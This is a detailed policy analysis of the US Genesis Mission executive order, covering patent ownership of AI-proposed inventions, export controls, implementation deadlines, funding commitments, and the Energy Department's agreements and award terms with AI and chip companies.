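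Export-control and classification laws apply regardless of a contract's terms. The department's directive requires export-control reviews for cooperative research agreements and a separate review for proposals involving "countries of risk". Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can legally count as an export, even at a US laboratory. Executive Order 13526 governs the classification of most national security information, and the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information. Officials have long experience of applying these rules to documents and equipment, but applying them to a trained model is harder because it may reproduce details from controlled data without storing a copy of any document.

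### Who would own a material that a model proposed

Suppose a company brings its AI model to a contractor-operated laboratory under a cooperative research agreement. Staff run the model on the laboratory's unpublished measurements, and the model proposes a new electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery. A robotic system makes a sample, and the sample works.

Under US patent law, ownership starts with the inventor, the person who "conceived" the invention by forming a complete and definite idea of it. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), published in the same issue of the Federal Register as the order, withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had applied the tests for joint inventors to people working with AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025),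 only a natural person can be an inventor, and the ordinary test of conception applies even where AI plays a significant role.

The table shows the usual result under section 3710a and the laboratory's contract if the parties have not agreed on something else.

| Who conceived the electrolyte | Who owns the patent | What the others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees alone | The company | A license for the government |
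| Laboratory employees alone | The laboratory's contractor, if it claims title | An option for the company on an exclusive license in an agreed field; a license for the government |
| Employees of both | The company and the contractor jointly | The same option for the company on the laboratory's share; a license for the government |
| No human being | Nobody, because there is no valid patent | Whatever the agreement and trade-secret law provide |

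If the company's employees alone conceived the electrolyte, the laboratory would own no part of the patent, even though its measurements made the discovery possible. Supplying data does not normally make someone an inventor. The laboratory would have to negotiate for a share before the work began.

The law is least clear when the model contributes most of the ideas. Suppose the staff asked only for an electrolyte that stays stable at high temperatures, and the model returned one exact composition. The company could say its engineers conceived the material by designing the search. A laboratory chemist could say conception came only when the experiment succeeded, a view courts have sometimes taken in unpredictable fields such as chemistry. A competitor could say no human conceived it. A legal note published by Mondaq, *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, advised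 applicants to make sure that at least one human had conceived each "claimed limitation", meaning each feature that defines the invention in the patent. In this example, the company would have difficulty showing that for the composition itself.

Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, argued that the new guidance had not changed the underlying law. They thought the office's new director wanted examiners to read the same court decisions more flexibly and grant more patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, considered the guidance a significant policy shift with major implications for research teams. Both can be right, because a company might now get a patent more easily and still lose it in court. Morgan Lewis recommended that companies document the human contribution, which in this example would mean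 recording who set the goal, who rejected other candidates and who altered the model's proposal.

Even without a patent, the electrolyte's composition is valuable information. The department could keep it confidential for five years or more under section 3710a, but once someone published it, anyone could use it unless another patent prevented that. A contract can settle who controls the information until it is published, and the department's 2026 sample terms give a model's outputs to whichever party developed them. Those terms do not fully resolve the example, in which laboratory staff ran a company's model on laboratory data.

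The company might also retrain its model on the laboratory's measurements. The new weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, could be worth more than the electrolyte because they might help find many other materials. The ownership rules in section 3710a and Bayh-Dole concern inventions, and weights are not normally patentable inventions. The parties therefore have to settle ownership by contract, so the model-sharing agreements in section 5(c)(i) matter more than their brief mention in the order suggests.

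### What "maximize public benefit" could require

Read literally, the public-benefit standard is demanding, because "maximize" means choosing the best available terms. For the electrolyte, that could mean offering licenses to every US battery maker, or requiring the company to share its test results through the Platform. It could also mean granting an exclusive license, because a company may refuse to build a factory if competitors can copy the product, and the public gains little if no one makes the battery. The order does not say whose benefit counts or how to weigh a lower price against a faster launch.

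The government itself might also benefit. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* argued that partnerships could help federal agencies learn from industry how to apply AI to research and to their own operations. That may be valuable, but officials would struggle to weigh it against giving up an exclusive license.

Existing law contains narrower standards that are easier to apply. Under the Bayh-Dole patent clause, an owner must take effective steps toward "practical application", which includes making the benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". An official can check whether a product is on sale and what it costs. The department also requires recipients of its Mission awards to make products resulting from their inventions substantially in the United States unless they obtain a waiver or modification, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces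 a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). This requirement is one definite form of public benefit, though it could also raise the products' price.

To judge whether Wright had met the order's standard, an outsider would need the agreement, the alternatives he rejected and some way to compare them. The order does not require him to publish any of this. His annual report must cover the "scope and outcomes" of partnerships, but it goes to the President and need not assess public benefit. Section 7(c) prevents anyone from suing to enforce the standard. Patents, papers and press releases can show what a partnership produced, but not whether different terms would have served the public better, so in practice the standard depends on Wright's own judgment.

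### What section 5(c) does not require

Section 5(c) does not require Wright to choose partners through open competition. Section 3710a excludes procurement contracts from its definition of a cooperative research agreement, so the government's competitive purchasing rules do not apply to these agreements. Laboratory directors must give special consideration to small businesses and prefer US businesses that promise to manufacture in the country. The standard technology-transfer clause in laboratory contracts also requires contractors to publicize opportunities for joint research, except for projects that outsiders propose. A large AI company could therefore become a partner without competing. The department did hold a competition for its 2026 Mission funding.

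The order does not require the department to publish its agreements either. Section 3710a requires each agency to keep a record of every cooperative research agreement, but does not require it to make the record public. Anyone can request an agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials can withhold confidential commercial terms, which are likely to include those a critic would most want to see, such as the scope of an exclusive license.

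Other laws restrict conflicts of interest much more than the order does. A federal criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. Section 3710a also requires agencies to review their conduct rules for cooperative research, including for cases in which a former employee negotiates with the agency. But most laboratory staff are not federal employees, so the main limits on them come from the laboratories' contracts. The department's 2026 sample terms for Mission awards also include a conflict-of-interest requirement.

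Section 5(c) also does not limit how companies train their commercial models on federal data. Copyright rarely restricts the use of data that federal employees produced and the government has published. Privacy, classification and export-control laws protect some categories of unpublished data, but many scientific measurements fall outside all of them. In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without explicit consent. The memorandum covers purchases, not cooperative research agreements, so a laboratory would need to write a similar limit into any such agreement.

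The order does not require the department to test a partner's model for dangerous abilities before connecting it to the Platform. A companion memorandum from the same office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, mainly systems whose outputs largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety. That rule would probably cover a model that controlled safety equipment at a reactor, but not one that suggested new alloys. The department's later sample terms include safety reviews for some models before release, which the order did not require.

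This omission matters most in biology. AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens, and the federal rules on such research were unfinished when Trump signed the order. In May 2025 he had ordered the government to replace its policy on high-risk pathogen research and revise its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. Sokhansanj and Arnold found in December that several of these updates were still incomplete. They also pointed out that a private scientist could take a model or dataset from the Mission and do the laboratory work independently, possibly beyond federal oversight. New rules for federally funded research might not solve this problem.

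## December 2025 to November 2026: what was done under each deadline

The order gave Energy Secretary Chris Wright six tasks with deadlines running to August 2026. It also gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 30 days to review Wright's list of national challenges and coordinate a longer one. The table compares the deadlines in the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) with the public record. The order does not require either official to publish the results, so the lack of a public document does not prove that a deadline was missed.

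| Task | Deadline | Public record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges | 23 January 2026 | The department published 26 on 12 February | Done; submission date unknown |
| Review that list and coordinate an expanded one (science adviser) | 30 days after Wright's submission, so 22 February if he used all his time | The White House announced the expansion on 22 July | Probably done late |
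| Identify computing, storage and networking resources | 22 February 2026 | Slides from 27 March list many of them; no published inventory | Probably done without publication; date unknown |
| Identify the first data and model assets | 24 March 2026 | Teams were testing a data catalog in January and a model registry in February | Done at least in part, without publication |
| Write a plan for bringing in outside data | 24 March 2026 | No published plan; experts were still working on security and user vetting on 27 March | Unknown; the security part was probably late |
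| Review robotic laboratories | 22 July 2026 | No published review | Unknown |
| Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge | 21 August 2026 | The department showed the Platform on 22 July | Done on a lenient reading |

Wright's first annual report to the President was due on 24 November 2026.

### The first $320 million

The Energy Department began funding the Mission before it had an official list of problems to solve. On 10 December 2025 it announced $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported that four laboratories would share $40 million for the American Science Cloud, the system for sharing AI models that the July 2025 budget law had called for. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds models for several fields of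 science and engineering. Other awards supported research that combined computing with high-energy physics, nuclear science and the basic energy sciences.

The cloud and the consortium became the civilian core of the Platform. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a Department of Energy slide deck from 27 March, shows them working alongside separate teams that NNSA funds. The Platform's funding therefore reflects the legal divide between NNSA, the department's weapons agency, and the rest of the department.

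Zhang noted that the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, so the awards seemed to mix new work with projects it had already planned. Some of this research would probably have gone ahead without the order.

### Where the 26 challenges came from

The department published its 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, 20 days after Wright's deadline for sending a list to Kratsios. He may still have met the deadline, since the order only required him to submit the list, not publish it. The challenges cover all six fields the order named, from advanced manufacturing to microelectronics. They include running the electric grid more cheaply and digitizing eight decades of paper records on nuclear research.

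Much of the selection of challenges happened before the order was issued. A slide deck from a July 2026 training course, LLNL's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), traces the list to 134 proposals that parts of the department submitted in late 2024, during the Biden administration. A first review reduced them to 33. Officials then merged overlapping proposals on biotechnology, critical minerals, materials and microelectronics, which left 26. The presenter reconstructed this history from archived files, so the exact numbers are less certain than official figures would be. But IFP also concluded that the challenges came largely from existing laboratory projects. For example, the nuclear energy challenge builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work on "digital twins", computer models of how a real reactor behaves.

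The laboratories' directors have no formal role under the order, but the laboratories seem to have had a large influence on Wright's list, because it drew on work they were already doing or had proposed. This made the list quick to produce and gave each challenge experts who were ready to start. It also made the Mission less likely to take up an important problem that no laboratory was working on.

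The Department of Energy's $293 million call for research teams in March covered 17 of the 26 challenges on its list, plus four technical needs of the Platform. The department said NNSA would handle the security challenges through a separate process.

### Computers, data and robots

Wright had until 22 February to identify the computers, storage and networks available to the Mission. Early that month Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, visited Brookhaven National Laboratory and said that the laboratories had far too little computing power. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he called the gap between what researchers could use and what the department had "massive".

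The department's March slides include much of what an inventory would contain. They list the supercomputing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, the network that links the laboratories, and a planned facility for storing scientific data. They also give a timeline for new supercomputers, some of which companies are helping to build. These items match the categories in section 3(c) fairly closely, so the department had probably done the inventory by late March. The slides don't show whether Wright had a complete inventory a month earlier.

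The evidence on data and models comes from slides that the Department of Energy (2026) prepared for a conference on its AI models. The slides describe a series of hackathons at which teams tried out early parts of the Platform. On 22 January, five teams tested the login system, the data catalog and access to computers, and found problems with each. On 18 February, ten or eleven teams tried the whole process, from finding data to running a computation and entering the trained model in a shared registry. More than 180 people attended a third event in April, which included six live demonstrations on systems such as Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer.

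The teams had to choose some initial datasets and models to run these tests, which is part of what section 3(d) required by 24 March. The hackathons do not show whether Wright also arranged the provenance tracking or finished the plan for outside data.

The security work looks unfinished. In February FedScoop expected Wright to set out a cybersecurity strategy for the data by the end of March. Three days after the deadline, the department wrote in a slide about the American Science Cloud that an expert group "is devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. This may not refer to the data plan in the order. If it does, the department missed the deadline for part of the work. The order gives no date for the vetting rules, so they could not be late.

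Even less is known about the review of robotic laboratories, which can run experiments with little human help. Wright visited Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025 to announce a partly automated system for studying microbes that live without oxygen. In July 2026 the White House gave four agencies a joint challenge to build laboratories that scientists could operate from anywhere in the country. Neither announcement mentions a completed review, though planning these laboratories would have required some knowledge of existing equipment.

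### The Platform demonstration

The department demonstrated the Platform on 22 July 2026, at a one-day summit in a Washington hotel. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration came after several delays and was a pre-recorded video. Some attendees were disappointed that it was not live. Others were impressed, including Jens Dilling, the director of the Thomas Jefferson laboratory, whose staff had built some of the components.

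Brian Spears, the Mission's technical director, has described the Platform as "federated", in an abstract published by the Krell Institute, a nonprofit that manages science fellowships. In a federated system, the computers and data can stay at separate laboratories while researchers reach them through shared software. The video showed how a researcher would do this:

- The researcher logs in once with an account from their own institution, which can be a laboratory, a university or a company.
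- They choose a commercial or government AI model through the "Model Access Gateway" and receive a key to use it, without a separate purchase.
- They can connect the model to laboratory datasets and to AI agents that set up and run simulations.
- They can also build tools of their own and link them to the Platform.

The single login matters for governance because each laboratory has its own contractor and security procedures. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that the login had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one. If the laboratories accept each other's users, they give up a little of their independence to the Platform. The department promised access to the 278 research teams, from 342 institutions, that it announced that day.

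### Did it meet the order's test?

Section 3(f) required Wright to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" for at least one national challenge by 21 August, if funding was available. The word "seek" means a serious attempt would be enough. The July demonstration took place 30 days before the deadline, so the department has a good case that it complied with the wording.

It is harder to show that the Platform worked on a challenge. FedScoop's account of the video does not mention one. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) includes short talks on grid and national security research, but they were part of Gil's keynote earlier in the day, not the demonstration.

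The best candidate is a weapons project from two months earlier. In May, NNSA twice dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over an Army site in Utah. NNSA's laboratories had designed the vehicle with AI and two supercomputers, and made it partly by 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it "the first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said the method was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. The project closely fits one of the February challenges, to shorten the time between designing and producing nuclear weapons systems.

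However, both supercomputers belong to NNSA, and its announcement does not mention the shared login, the model gateway or data from outside the weapons complex. NNSA could perhaps have built Aires Tide the same way without the Platform. The live demonstrations at the April hackathon may be better evidence, because they used the common tools and at least one of the early teams was working on microelectronics, a topic on the challenge list. But the department presented the demonstrations as tests of how well the parts fitted together.

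Gil described progress on two challenges in the Department of Energy newsletter he sent at the end of August, shortly after the deadline, but did not announce an initial operating capability. Researchers at SLAC had made their computer model of a particle accelerator more than a million times faster, and a Brookhaven team had used AI to find two biological molecules that capture terbium, a rare earth metal. Gil did not link either result to the Platform in the newsletter.

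Many teams were still at an early stage later in the year. More than 450 people attended another hackathon, which the Department of Energy said gave them "a strong starting point" for connecting their work to the Platform. This suggests that by late 2026 most of the Mission's research did not yet depend on the Platform. It does not show that Wright failed the test, because a first version is supposed to be incomplete.

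### From 26 challenges to 33

The White House expanded the Mission beyond the Energy Department on the day of the summit. The list of challenges grew to 33. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) described some of the additions as new and others as subsets of existing challenges.

Judging by the titles, the list of challenges changed more than the increase of seven suggests. About ten challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which has the full list, have no clear predecessor in February. Four of these are about health, and others concern biological threats, software flaws, and data from space missions. Four of the February titles on nuclear research and weapons production disappeared, and one broad new title seems to cover most of the same work. The order has no procedure for removing a challenge, but officials could get a similar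 result by merging several.

The White House and the Energy Department published slightly different lists of challenges. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes a challenge on managing natural resources, led by the Interior Department, that is not among the 33 titles in the Energy Department's document.

The expansion came five months after Kratsios's likely deadline. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told FedScoop that it had been "in development for a number of months", so Kratsios's office may have started on time and taken longer than the order allowed. Section 4(c) requires agencies to use the Platform for work on the challenges only after the expanded list exists, so the delay probably kept that duty from taking effect before July.

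The expansion also gave Kratsios a more visible role. The White House described the Mission that day as "led by the White House", although the department still said in November that it led the Mission.

### How many agencies joined

Counts of the participating agencies range from about 15 to 20. In July, the White House wrote of "more than 15" agencies, while FedScoop and the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported 20 after the same summit. The Mission's growth therefore does not explain the difference.

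The two figures are compatible, because 20 is more than 15, and they probably also reflect different ways of counting agencies. The White House announcement names 12 departments and independent agencies, if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is counted as its parent, the Commerce Department. Counting the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and NNSA separately from their parent departments brings the total to 15. The department repeated the figure of 20 in November, and it is the better one to use for formal participants. Wilkinson's figure that month, "around 15", looks like a looser version of the White House's wording.

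Participation also varies a lot. NASA announced that it "is exploring" how its data and missions could help. Veterans Affairs is much further along, since copies of its patient records and genetic data are already at Oak Ridge, but its partnership with the Energy Department dates from 2016, nine years before the order.

### What the $5 billion consists of

The White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" without a breakdown, and the agencies' figures add up to less than half of that.

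| Agency | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | More than $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Several challenges |
| Defense Department | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 | Several challenges |
| National Science Foundation | More than $400 million | Not given | 20 test beds for experiments |
| National Science Foundation | $100 million | Not given | Preparing datasets for AI |
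| Energy Department | More than $250 million | Up to three years | Research awards |
| Interior Department | About $110 million | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | Data and research |
| NASA | More than $100 million (estimate) | "Next few years" | Not given |

These add up to nearly $2.5 billion, or about $2.2 billion if the White House left out the Energy Department's own awards. The total excludes the $800 million that companies and other partners had promised by July, mostly in computing time, access to AI models and other in-kind contributions.

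At least some of the money comes from older programs. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* counts spending from fiscal year 2025, which ended almost two months before Trump signed the order. NIST (2026) said that one of its AI centers, which works to defend power grids and other infrastructure from cyberattacks, "aligns with" several challenges.

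The largest single item, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was a forecast. The department announced it before fiscal year 2027 had begun and before Congress had settled that year's spending. Part of the money may well be for new work. Skinner, writing for the nonprofit SSTI, reported that the department would spend $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027 on a computing system for biosecurity, developed with Lawrence Livermore. That would still be only about an eighth of the $1.3 billion.

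So the $5 billion includes new projects, existing programs and plans for later years, and the public figures do not show how much goes to each. Relabeling existing programs can be legitimate. Section 5(a) directs agencies to align their current AI programs with the Mission, partly to avoid duplication, and an older program could become more useful if its researchers gained access to the Platform. But $5 billion in commitments does not mean $5 billion in additional research. A better measure would be how much agencies changed what they fund, which they have not published.

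### Are there too many goals?

In July 2026, before the expansion, IFP argued that even 26 challenges were too many. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the Mission, had one goal. IFP thought that with so many challenges, the department would spread its money and attention too thinly and struggle to explain to Congress what success would look like. It advised the department to choose a handful of priorities with measurable outcomes. It also wanted the department to decide whether its main aim was to solve the challenges or to build a general tool for scientists, because the two might need different programs.

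The department's ambitions support the point about resources. The LLNL slides include the question of what ten-year problem scientists could solve in two years with 200 dedicated people and unlimited computing power. At that scale, 33 challenges would need 6,600 people.

Some of the challenges already have measurable targets. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported that the department wants to develop nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Of the four health challenges added in July, only the one on drugs sets a target with a date, to halve development time within ten years. Other targets are weaker than they look. IFP summarized the grid challenge as seeking at least a 10 percent improvement in electricity cost and reliability, but the department's March slides promised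 "up to 10 percent", which a 1 percent improvement would satisfy.

The department's main answer is that the variety is useful. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* calls the government's priorities in energy, science and security "stress tests" for the Platform. A system that helps with both fusion and microelectronics is more likely to help with other problems too. Gil has also suggested a way to narrow the work over time. At Brookhaven, he said good problems for AI are those on which a model keeps improving as it gets larger and has more data, and that teams who find them should receive more computing power. The department could therefore start with a long list and shift resources toward whatever works.

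This is a reasonable way to build a general research tool, and it avoids committing to only a few fields before anyone knows where AI will help most. It is less convincing as an answer about accountability. In December 2025, Gil told the House Science Committee that the measures of success were computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists use them. The Mission could do well on all four without any change in electricity bills or reactor schedules.

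The order limited how far the department could follow IFP's advice. Section 4(a) required at least 20 challenges, so Wright could not have submitted a list of five. He could still rank the challenges, fund a few of them heavily, and publish a target and a date for each. IFP expected even this to draw complaints from laboratories that lost out and from their members of Congress. Wright must also update the list every year to reflect "progress achieved", which will be difficult for challenges that have no target.

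## December 2025 to November 2026: the agreements made with companies

The Energy Department brought companies into the Mission through memoranda of understanding, a membership body called the Genesis Mission Consortium, research awards, and pledges of free computing and AI tools. It also worked with chipmakers on new supercomputers. The research awards have detailed, public contract terms, while the announcements of the memoranda and pledges contain very few terms.

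### The 24 memoranda of understanding

On 18 December 2025, less than a month after Trump signed the order, the Department of Energy announced memoranda with 24 organizations. They included most of the leading US AI developers, though not Meta, and many of the companies that sell chips and computing to those developers.

| Main business | Signatories |
|---|---|
| General AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
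| Chips | AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel, Nvidia |
| Cloud services, computers and data centers | Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| AI for science and engineering | Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI |
| Software, consulting and prize competitions | Accenture, DrivenData, Palantir, XPRIZE |

Kratsios called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". The department more cautiously described the signatories as organizations "interested in collaborating", which is probably more accurate. Each signatory had answered a public request for information or had an active project with the department or one of its laboratories. The announcement does not show which ones had projects.

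It also does not include the text of any memorandum, or assign any signatory a project, budget or deadline. Such memoranda are usually not binding, so the department probably could not force a signatory to contribute, and a signatory could not use its memorandum to demand laboratory data.

The department mentioned one technical condition, that anything made for the Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should run on hardware from different makers. This could keep the laboratories from depending on one chip company, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the signatories agreed to be bound by it.

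Neither route to a memorandum involved a competition. But the department kept two requests for information open until January 2026, one on AI models and one on national security, and said it wanted more collaborators. The list included direct rivals in both chips and AI models, so a memorandum gave no company an exclusive position.

### The Consortium

The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February 2026 to give companies, laboratories and universities a single point of contact. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026), the Consortium would match partners, publicize funding, execute agreements and track projects. Members would also get workshops, technology showcases and an annual meeting.

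The department chose TechWerx to run the Consortium. TechWerx is a "partnership intermediary", an organization that helps a federal agency find and work with outside partners. RTI International, a private nonprofit research institute, operates TechWerx. RTI International's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* describes the institute's role as managing the Consortium's partnerships, projects and relations with members. This arrangement may be quicker than running the Consortium from a federal office. It may also make the Consortium harder to examine, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies' records and generally does not cover a contractor's internal papers.

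Much of the technical work falls to four working groups, on AI models, data standards, computing and cloud infrastructure, and robotics. Their tasks include checking that models are reliable and setting standards for data governance, FedScoop reported. The department calls the groups "member-driven", but its launch announcement does not mention a board, a voting rule or a membership fee. It refers organizations that want to join to the Consortium's website. RTI International expects the groups to lead to joint work under "future project agreements", so membership alone does not determine who will pay for a project or own its results.

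By 22 July the Consortium had 63 members: all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations (Department of Energy, 2026). The department had presented academic institutions as part of the Consortium in February, but in July it was only just "expanding engagement" to universities. So for at least the first five months, the laboratories and companies were better placed than universities to shape the working groups.

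That matters for the groups on data standards and cloud infrastructure, because some members sell products that the standards will affect. A cloud company knows a lot about moving large datasets between sites, but it would also benefit from a standard that suits its own service. Standards bodies in many industries face the same problem and usually deal with it by publishing drafts, recording objections and requiring members to disclose relevant patents. The launch announcement mentions none of these practices, though Wright could still reject a group's advice.

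### The $293 million call for research teams

On 17 March 2026, the department began its largest open competition for the Mission, offering $293.76 million to research teams. Applicants did not have to join the Consortium, and winning an award did not make them members. Nonmembers could also use the Consortium's service for helping applicants find partners. These rules reduced the risk that companies would have to join, or donate, to be considered for federal money.

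The Department of Energy offered two kinds of award:

- Phase I awards give small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI could greatly improve a particular piece of research. A team needs partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories or scientific user facilities, industry, and universities or other organizations. Company partners are therefore optional.
- Phase II awards support large teams for three years. Each team must include at least one company and at least one laboratory or user facility.

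The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) estimated that a Phase II award would be worth $6 million to $15 million in total. The department expected only a small fraction of Phase I teams to advance to Phase II after a review at six months, and the other projects would end.

A company could count toward the team requirements without taking federal money, but the application had to describe the company's intellectual contribution. This made it harder for a team to meet the requirements by adding a company in name only.

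The department also expected the companies on a team to receive, in total, up to 20 percent of the requested budget. A separate rule required each funded company to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of its own research, or half the cost of demonstrating or commercializing a technology.

For example, if a team asks for $10 million, its companies could expect up to about $2 million of that. To receive the full $2 million for research, they would have to do work costing at least $2.5 million and contribute $500,000 themselves. They could contribute staff time or services instead of cash, but they could not use their independent research budgets, which they might already be partly recovering through other federal contracts.

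### Who won the awards

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions and announced 278 selections on 22 July. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives the following breakdown.

| Type of organization | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
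| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Companies made up 46 percent of the institutions but led only 7 percent of the projects, so most joined teams led by a university or laboratory.

Company participation could be concentrated in a single project. *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (Wagner, 2026) describes the largest selection, a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project with 32 partners, more than 20 of them from industry. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, which aims to use AI from reactor design and licensing through construction and operation. The project's budget is four times the top of the department's estimated range for a large team. The department had amended the call in April to allow budgets outside that range "when appropriate".

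On 8 October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than the sum of the July and October figures. The department did not explain the difference in its headline figures. By November the projects involved 369 institutions.

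Based on these figures, at least 32 projects, or about 11 percent of the total, include a company: the 19 that companies lead, the nuclear project, and the 12 large October awards, for which the rules required a company partner. The figures do not give the actual share, which is probably much higher because 157 companies were already involved in July. However, many Phase I teams could consist of only a university and a laboratory.

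One of the October awards went to a team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company building a fusion demonstration device called SPARC. The team will build a digital twin, a simulation of SPARC, to improve how the device operates. Public money will help the company develop its own technology. The public could benefit if fusion power reaches the grid sooner or if other researchers can use the methods. The contract largely determines how much others can reuse.

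### The standard terms

Section 5(c) of the order required Wright to develop standard agreements and clear intellectual property policies. The Department of Energy came closest to doing so on 2 July 2026, when it posted sample agreements for teams selected under the call. It later posted a second revision, so the terms in signed agreements may differ from those first posted.

Each award involves at least two agreements. The first is an "other transaction" agreement between the department and the recipient. The department either pays the recipient for reaching milestones or reimburses its costs. The second is a project agreement among the team members, which allocates intellectual property. If a national laboratory is on the team, the project agreement can include an "AI Bridge Agreement" covering the laboratory's work with the other members.

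Under the milestone version, the department can withhold payment until it accepts the work and can end the agreement if the team misses a deadline. The recipient must also disclose any inventions before it can be paid, which gives it a strong reason to report them promptly.

Officials put matching terms into the laboratories' existing management contracts. A July amendment to Fermilab's contract added a clause that applies only to work under this call and offers two sets of data terms.

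| | Open research | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The team is free to publish, and the department encourages it | The team may keep curated data and model data confidential, normally for up to five years |
| Government's rights in data it receives | Unlimited | Restricted for protected data, then unlimited when protection ends |
| Limits on foreign access in the data clause | None | Approval needed for access or licenses for certain foreign-controlled entities |

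For projects on the second set of terms, Fermilab's clause requires the team to allocate rights in "AI artifacts" (datasets, code, model weights, prompts and outputs) before work begins. This is an important addition because patent and technology-transfer statutes leave the ownership of model weights largely to contracts. The parties still choose who gets the weights, but they must agree before a model becomes valuable.

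The second set of terms also includes a "U.S. First Deployment" rule. For two years after a project ends, the team needs the department's approval to license its inventions to a foreign-controlled company or give that company access to unpublished data. But the team may release the same material under a free, open-source license. A French company could therefore download a model that the team would need approval to license to it privately. The rule mainly protects a commercial head start for US companies. Other laws, such as export controls, cover the secrecy of sensitive work.

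A separate provision lets the department end a company's rights immediately if it decides that the company's bankruptcy creates an unmanageable risk of data or inventions reaching a country of concern, such as China or Russia. This protects public research, but it could worry investors in a start-up whose main asset is a model trained with laboratory data.

The rules for foreign partners became stricter during the competition. In April, the department told applicants that a foreign institution could join a team but not lead it. The July sample agreement bars foreign entities from receiving awards or subawards unless the department grants a waiver. A team that had included a foreign partner based on the April guidance might therefore have needed a waiver after being selected.

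Wagner, a lawyer who advises government contractors, warned companies to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before accepting the terms. He noted that an "other transaction" agreement lets the department seek broad rights to use new inventions and require manufacturing in the United States. He was worried about the government's bargaining power, whereas critics of public-private partnerships often worry that flexible agreements favor companies.

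The terms meet much of section 5(c)'s call for standard agreements, but only for one program. Fermilab's clause expressly excludes the laboratory's other work. The sample terms do not apply to the memoranda, the Consortium pledges or the supercomputer partnerships.

### The $2.4 billion in pledges

On 8 October 2026, at a White House science summit, the administration announced $2.4 billion in pledges to the Consortium, about three times the July figure of $800 million. In *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, Wilkinson (2026) reported that 11 partners had pledged AI tools and computing credits, which let researchers use a company's computers or models up to a stated value.

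| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| Six other partners combined | About $400 million |

The last row is the announced total minus the five known pledges. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the full $2.4 billion to the five named companies, but their pledges total only $2 billion. Wilkinson counted 11 partners, which accounts for the gap.

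The July and October figures probably overlap, so adding them could overstate what partners promised. Together they come to $3.2 billion, but in November the Department of Energy credited Consortium partners with $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. Some of the July money was for other things, such as expertise and direct research funding, which could explain part of the difference.

Nvidia set the value of its own pledge, spread it over five years, and described the money as covering more than credits for the Consortium. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, reported that the money would support university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve government needs, but that Nvidia had not said how much would go to each. Cloud providers are among the main buyers of Nvidia's chips, so some of the money could return to Nvidia as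 sales.

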